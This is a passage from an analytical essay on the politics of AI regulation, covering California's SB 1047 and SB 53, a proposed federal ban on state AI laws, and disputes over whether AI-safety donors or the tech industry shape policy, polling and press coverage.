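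Lovely also reported, in The American Prospect, that three of the signers, Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, had taken $4.2 million over their careers, $2.7 million of it from leading AI companies and investors and the rest from software companies whose trade groups opposed the bill. Both figures include gifts from employees. In a Guardian opinion piece, *Californians Want Controls on AI*, Lovely (2024) shortened this to more than $4 million from "the industry", which makes the tie sound closer than it was. His better evidence of coordination is that an a16z partner was the first to publish the letter.

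On the specific claims he chose, Lovely is mostly right about what the bill required. But when he wrote "brazenly lied" in The Nation, he also alleged an intent to deceive, which the bill's text can't prove. a16z did not respond to Transformer's request for comment. Lovely and Transformer accepted that there was a reasonable case against the bill and named Ball among its good-faith critics.

### Why the bill passed and then failed

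SB 1047's passage through the legislature supports the capture theory more than any other part of the bill's history. It passed the Assembly 49–15 and the Senate 29–9, over the objections of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Lovely argues that it passed because voters liked it. Most of the polls he cited came from groups that favoured the bill, but in a September survey, an opponent of the bill helped word the arguments against it, and 62 percent of Californians still supported it, with 25 percent against.

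That makes it hard to say that donors imposed the bill on an unwilling public. But it doesn't show that voters were asking for the bill before pollsters described it to them. Legislators may also have seen little risk in voting yes, since everyone knew Newsom might veto the bill and they hadn't overridden a governor's veto since 1979.

The industry was less united than the argument from outcomes assumes. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* lists Elon Musk's xAI and smaller companies such as Notion and Imbue as supporters of the bill. More than 110 current and former employees of the top AI companies also supported it. Anthropic considered the final version good on balance, although Brice (2024) reported that its letter to Newsom stopped short of support. Lovely had predicted in August that, of the major AI companies, only Anthropic might come to support the bill.

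Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security", as quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. Lovely found this absurd because the result was to regulate neither large models nor small ones. Lovely blamed the industry's campaign, in which a16z had hired a lobbyist close to Newsom. He thought the "death knell" was probably a statement by Nancy Pelosi that cited both Li and the congressional letter.

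Other explanations for Newsom's veto fit just as well. Many people expected Wiener to run for Pelosi's seat, possibly against her daughter. Astral Codex Ten pointed to Ron Conway, an investor who had helped Newsom survive the 2021 recall election. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, offered the least conspiratorial explanation in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). She thought a cautious governor was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organised local opposition, especially from the industry that causes the biggest swings in the state's income tax revenue. If Cutler is right, the technology industry has political power even without spending money to get it, which supports Lovely's general view better than his story about a pressure campaign.

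### The attempt to bar state AI laws

In Washington, the industry pushed for a ban on state AI regulation. Republicans put a ten-year ban in President Trump's 2025 budget bill, which passed the House by one vote. Lovely described how the ban worked in *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* (Obsolete, 29 June 2025). The Senate version offered states a share of $500 million in new broadband money. A state that took any of it and kept regulating AI risked losing its share of a $42.5 billion fund.

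OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z had all asked the Trump administration to override state laws in some form, and a Meta-funded group was spending a seven-figure sum on advertising for the ban. Microsoft and Anthropic had not mentioned overriding state laws in their submissions. By June, a lobbyist for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta was pushing for the ban, according to a Financial Times report that Lovely cited, while Anthropic's chief executive publicly called it "far too blunt an instrument". One industry lobbyist told Lovely that the ban was a "fluke" that came from a16z, not the largest companies, though all of them wanted it.

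Supporters of the ban complained of a patchwork of conflicting state laws. When Lovely asked for examples of laws that made contradictory demands, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, could only point to 57 different definitions of AI. Lovely's reply is good against the claim that the laws conflict but weaker against the underlying complaint, because fifty sets of rules can be expensive to follow even if no two contradict each other. Lovely acknowledged that inconsistent rules can create a large compliance burden. A writer at AEI, a conservative think tank, preferred a five-year pause to give Congress time to write a national law.

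Lovely thought the ban's progress showed "how much Silicon Valley can override the preferences of the public". Two days later the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, and he added an update calling the vote a "stunning defeat". If the veto of SB 1047 shows that safety donors didn't control Sacramento, then by the same reasoning the Senate vote shows that a16z and its allies didn't control Washington, at least on that day.

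The vote does not show that safety donors controlled legislation. The Future of Life Institute lobbied against the ban on state AI rules, but so did more than 140 civil society groups, and Republicans with other concerns were decisive. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children and musicians; Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* noted that her state already had a law against unauthorised AI use of artists' work. Others objected to special treatment for technology companies or wanted to defend states' rights. By August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were pushing again to block state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).

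### Policies that safety groups did get

The most serious counterexample to Lovely's argument is the Biden administration's October 2022 decision to restrict exports of advanced semiconductors to China. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* argues that the rules "gave every indication of being carefully directed by" Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy had funded heavily. Members and alumni of the centre held senior White House posts from which they could dictate the rules' contents, and they had already written in favour of using export rules to slow China's progress in AI.

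If that is right, people from an EA-funded institution made binding federal policy far more consequential than SB 1047. But the evidence consists of careers and published opinions. The officials may have joined both the centre and the government because they already held those views, and denying chips to a military rival would appeal to many people with no interest in effective altruism. Lovely does not appear to have addressed this case. He couldn't rebut it by citing the fate of SB 1047, because no legislature voted on the chip controls.

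President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is a second example. It required developers to report on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which Ball regarded as a mark of "doomer thought". RAND, which had EA funding, helped draft the order. But the thresholds triggered reports rather than limits, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ball's own account of Congress is also evidence against lasting control by safety groups. Chuck Schumer, whose AI staff had included Horizon fellows, held forums with more than 150 participants, and in May 2024 the Senate's AI working group largely advised against rushing into onerous rules.

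SB 53 is a harder case for Lovely's argument because it is a binding AI safety law that passed. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it leaves out SB 1047's liability for catastrophes. On Bluesky, Lovely called it a "pared down redux" of the earlier bill. Safety advocates had won the provisions that companies could most easily accept, and the premise that such laws fail when the industry resists now holds only for stronger laws.

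Congress had passed nothing comparable by late 2026. Nolan and Forlini reported in September that the Trump administration was trying to prevent AI regulation because it feared losing ground to China and a fall in the stock market. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic issued loud warnings that month, Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown.

By mid-November several safety bills were pending, including the AI Kill Switch Act and an AI Incident Reporting Act. Blackburn, who had helped defeat the ban on state laws, also had a bill pending that would override them. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, a post addressed to people who work in AI, ethanelasky (2026) thought Congress might pass a bipartisan safety bill in its next session. People involved in the drafting had also told ethanelasky about possible conditions for government-licensed AI evaluators. One would bar evaluators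 from taking money from funders with ties to AI companies, which might exclude any group that Coefficient Giving supports, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. This account is second-hand and the drafts may change, but donors who controlled the legislation would probably not let it exclude their own grantees.

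## Whether funding manufactures or discredits warnings about AI

Two popular explanations of why people talk about AI killing everyone contradict each other. The first is that technology companies spread the story to make their products sound powerful or to delay regulation. The second, which is Sacks's, is that donors tied to effective altruism paid for the story and the industry is the victim. The first explanation became popular on the left, but Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance had also taken up versions of it by December 2024, when Lovely examined it in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*

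The two camps overlap. AlgorithmWatch points out that OpenAI and Open Philanthropy have both paid for research on keeping very advanced AI under human control. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. So donors and a few safety-minded start-ups might benefit while the rest of the industry loses.

### What technology chiefs say about extinction

Lovely tested the first explanation by reasoning that if talk of extinction helped Big Tech, the heads of the biggest technology companies should do a lot of it. He reviewed their public statements and found that, among the current leaders, only Elon Musk said explicitly that AI poses an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the technology to a microwave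 oven.

Lovely's best evidence comes from 2014. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting that year to get him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. This is more direct evidence than the other executives' silence, which could have many causes, because it reports why the warnings worried one chief executive.

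The founders of the AI start-ups had also softened their warnings. In early 2015 Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023 he was saying he didn't think people would go extinct. The only downside he named in a September 2024 essay was disruption to jobs. Dario Amodei published 14,000 words on the benefits of AI that October, partly to shake off his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely blamed pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, though he allowed that the founders might have changed their minds.

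Some of the evidence is less clear-cut, and Lovely reported part of it himself. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Google's Sundar Pichai told CBS that the downside of AI was that humanity might lose control of it. A reader commented that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had called runaway AI "a real problem" in February 2023, four months before he told WIRED he wasn't worried.

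The same reader raised a better objection, drawn from an academic paper on open-source AI. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, argued against regulating open-source AI, while OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, argued that the most powerful models shouldn't be open. Both positions suited Microsoft. A company can therefore profit from an argument its chief executive never makes, and a survey of chief executives wouldn't show this.

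Lovely's test is also of little use for judging start-ups. Apple gains nothing from sounding dangerous, but a young company trying to convince investors that its technology will change the world might. Lovely acknowledged at the start of his article that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said AI could lead to extinction. He replied that AI companies no longer needed such fears to attract money and engineers, if they ever had. As evidence that the founders were sincere, he cited how early they spoke up and an employee at one of the companies who told him that the concern was usually genuine. The early dates are decent evidence, since Altman wrote his warning before OpenAI existed. But in June 2015, as he was co-founding the company, Altman also said that AI would probably end the world and that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

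The warnings have since grown louder again. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone within the decade. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, but also set out how Anthropic would go on developing AI. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist had already signed the July letter on slowing AI research. Even at Microsoft, Mustafa Suleyman was writing about "the AI containment and alignment challenge", though the passage Willison (2026) quotes doesn't mention extinction.

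This undercuts Lovely's explanation for the softening, because pressure from investors should have been at its strongest by September, when both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public (Fortune, 2026). Sceptics have seen the companies' talk of danger as a way of making their products seem all-powerful (Fortune, 2026). That may explain some of what executives say, but it doesn't fit well with statements by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, because they seem unlikely to attract investors. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 percent and said that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

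### The polls behind "propaganda money"

Sacks supported the opposite theory with poll results in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money", as Roytburg reported. Lovely does not appear to have answered this argument.

The polls show a gap between the United States and China, which differ in many ways besides their philanthropists. China's government controls the press and promotes AI as a national goal, so one could just as well ask why Chinese respondents are so enthusiastic. To blame the donors, Sacks would need to show that American opinion of AI worsened after their money arrived, and that it worsened more than in other rich countries where they spent little. An experiment that showed the funded material to a randomly chosen group, then compared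 their views with those of people who hadn't seen it, would be better evidence. Roytburg's article mentions no evidence of either kind.

Another test is whether people's worries match the donors' message. Adelstein told Roytburg that they mostly don't, and polling from 2026 gives him some support. Lichtenberg cites three trackers in which opinion on data centres shifted in February and March from an even three-way split to majority opposition. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 percent said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about higher electricity rates. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov poll both found at least 71 percent opposed to a data centre in their own area, which made data centres less popular than nuclear plants.

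Worrying about electricity bills is very different from worrying about human extinction. Grants that Open Philanthropy had been making since 2016 also don't easily explain the sudden turn in early 2026. But these polls asked about data centres, and people can object to one next door while liking the software it runs. Years of warnings may also have made some respondents readier to object. Lichtenberg's own theory is that resentment of data centres gave Coxon an audience that earlier critics had lacked.

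### Jacob Coxon's hundred million views

Coxon's thread on X had more than 115 million views by the day after he posted it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and accusations of a coordinated campaign soon followed. Lovely dismissed them in Obsolete that week, arguing that if an astroturf campaign could get over 100 million views in a day, "the AI industry would have a much better image".

The argument is that if that kind of reach were for sale, the richer side would already have bought it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks donors simply purchased the audience, but it is less convincing as a general rule, because money may help a message people are ready to believe much more than one they dislike. Lichtenberg's comparison with earlier resignations is better evidence. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving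 Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. Safety donors were already spending heavily by then, so their money can't by itself explain why Coxon's post did so much better.

A post that spreads on its own can still have publicists behind it. Two weeks later, Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a public relations firm with many AI safety clients, had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said he wasn't working with any outside organisation. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*, reposted the outlet's summary. An unnamed source added that DEY. had booked Nate Soares, a prominent AI safety figure, in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement. If true, this matters more than the bookings for Coxon, because it suggests that someone at the firm knew about the announcement beforehand.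 Lovely made his remark before the report came out, so he wasn't replying to it.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wants to build human-level AI himself, makes a broader case in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argues that Coxon belonged to the effective-altruism (EA) movement before he worked on a large AI model. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics, which has reportedly received money from two EA funds. In 2022 he reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Goertzel calls the exact amount "online gossip" because the records no longer seem to be public.

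If Goertzel is right about the history, Coxon didn't become alarmed only because of what he saw at work, as many people inferred from his resignation. But a scholarship four years before he resigned doesn't show that anyone paid him to quit, and Goertzel thinks Coxon's fears are heartfelt. Coxon also told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Giving up money is good evidence that he is sincere, but he could still be wrong about AI.

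The size of the audience doesn't show whether he was right. Lichtenberg cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and sometimes starts through an accident of timing. Cruz was among those who responded within two days. He had once promoted a version of the Big Tech theory but now called the risk "scary as hell".

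### Reporters on donors' money

The accusers have a stronger case about journalism, where the money can be traced to particular articles. In late 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) revealed that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter. The money came from a fellowship run by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and one of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, appeared in the story. NBC then quietly added a disclosure.

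Tarbell, which also gets money from Coefficient Giving, has placed fellows at Bloomberg, TIME, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times. The industry's allies say these newsrooms are accepting free labour and tilting their coverage toward an ideology. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that the centre keeps a strict firewall and "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company said the newsrooms' own editors supervise the fellows, though none would discuss it on the record. Coefficient Giving said it had no part in coverage decisions.

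Tani thought the fellows had produced real scoops, including stories that were positive about AI and stories that criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He still advised editors to think twice about taking reporters paid by a group with a point of view, given how little the public trusts the press. His own outlet, Semafor, had taken a Tarbell fellow but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

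NBC should have disclosed the connection from the start. But who paid the reporter doesn't affect whether OpenAI made those threats. Tani also writes that the company's frustration was not with the reporting. A firewall is also a good answer to the charge that donors dictate stories.

That answer is weaker against a subtler worry, that funding affects which subjects get covered. A donor who pays for AI reporters gets more reporting on AI without editing any of it, and checking each article for accuracy won't reveal that effect. Finding out whether the fellowships favour warnings about catastrophe would require comparing the fellows' stories with those of other reporters on the same beat, and Tani cites no such comparison.

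### Lovely's own funding, and his rule about conflicts

Lovely takes money from the same world. According to the disclosure on Obsolete, his newsletter is partly funded by a grant from JueYan Zhang, made through the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and has "complete editorial independence". He was previously a reporter in residence at the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, described Lovely, who wrote the Jacobin article on SB 1047, as "himself an effective altruist, one of our few really committed socialists", and said he was grateful to have him as an ally. Anyone who distrusts the network could reasonably count Lovely as part of it.

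In effect, Lovely's defence is a principle from the end of his December 2024 article, that "conflicts alone aren't discrediting" and people should judge arguments and evidence on their merits. Adelstein similarly told Roytburg that a few rich people agreeing with a warning is no argument against it. But Lovely also called it "a good instinct" to prefer experts with no stake in the companies, such as the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

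These positions are compatible if one separates arguments from testimony. Anyone can check Lovely's claim that the industry outspends safety groups on lobbying, and his grant doesn't change the figures. A speaker's interests matter much more for testimony. To accept Lovely's report that AI founders are privately sincere, readers have to trust both him and his unnamed source. Hubinger's 10 percent is testimony too, and so is a chief executive's assurance that everything will be fine.

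By that standard, Lovely treats his opponents unevenly. He mostly argued with a16z on the merits but was less careful with Fei-Fei Li and Zoe Lofgren. Both made claims about a bill that anyone could read, so a16z's stake in Li's company and Lofgren's career donations had no bearing on whether those claims were true. Lovely does disclose his own funder, as he wanted Li's investor disclosed. But by using the word "parroting," he dismissed her opinion as a product of the money. Lovely never says that funding alone refutes his opponents, but like Sacks when he brings up Moskovitz, he clearly expects it to lower the reader's opinion of them.

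### Too close to the companies

Some critics of EA money want much tougher limits on AI than Sacks would accept. Williams argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (November 2026) that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. He wanted "humanists" to lead instead. Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had received Open Philanthropy money, warned in the same magazine that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with happy AIs.

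The ties go beyond Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI. Goertzel says that 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group that Open Philanthropy funded, has for years encouraged young people to take jobs at the leading AI companies. If Williams is right about the effect of these ties, the donors' money makes warnings about AI milder, the reverse of what Sacks alleges. That effect is harder to establish than the ties themselves. Hubinger, for example, still worked at Anthropic when he said the company had no concrete plan.

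On 30 November 2026, Lovely posted *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* on the forum LessWrong under the name garrison (2026). He argued that AI safety funders worry too much about funding partisan groups, because taking up a popular issue makes a politician look better without making the issue look worse. He pointed out that right-wing users had applauded Bernie Sanders for opposing Flock surveillance cameras, and that President Trump had retreated on tariffs under heavy partisan criticism. Lovely wanted money for right-wing groups as well, and expected few recipients to refuse it just because the donor also funded the other side.

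Lovely gives few examples and doesn't consider any popular cause that stalled after one party adopted it. He described Trump as perhaps the only person whose agreement was necessary and sufficient for a freeze or pause on frontier AI, and thought winning him over would take "heavy engagement in politics". He made this prediction about Trump as a participant advising one side on how to spend its money, though an observer might make it too.

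Lovely also recommended that donors pay to make AI risk more prominent, which is close to what Sacks accuses them of doing. But Lovely thinks the public already wants AI companies regulated aggressively, so the money would amplify an existing opinion. Sacks thinks the money created that opinion, which his two poll numbers can't establish.
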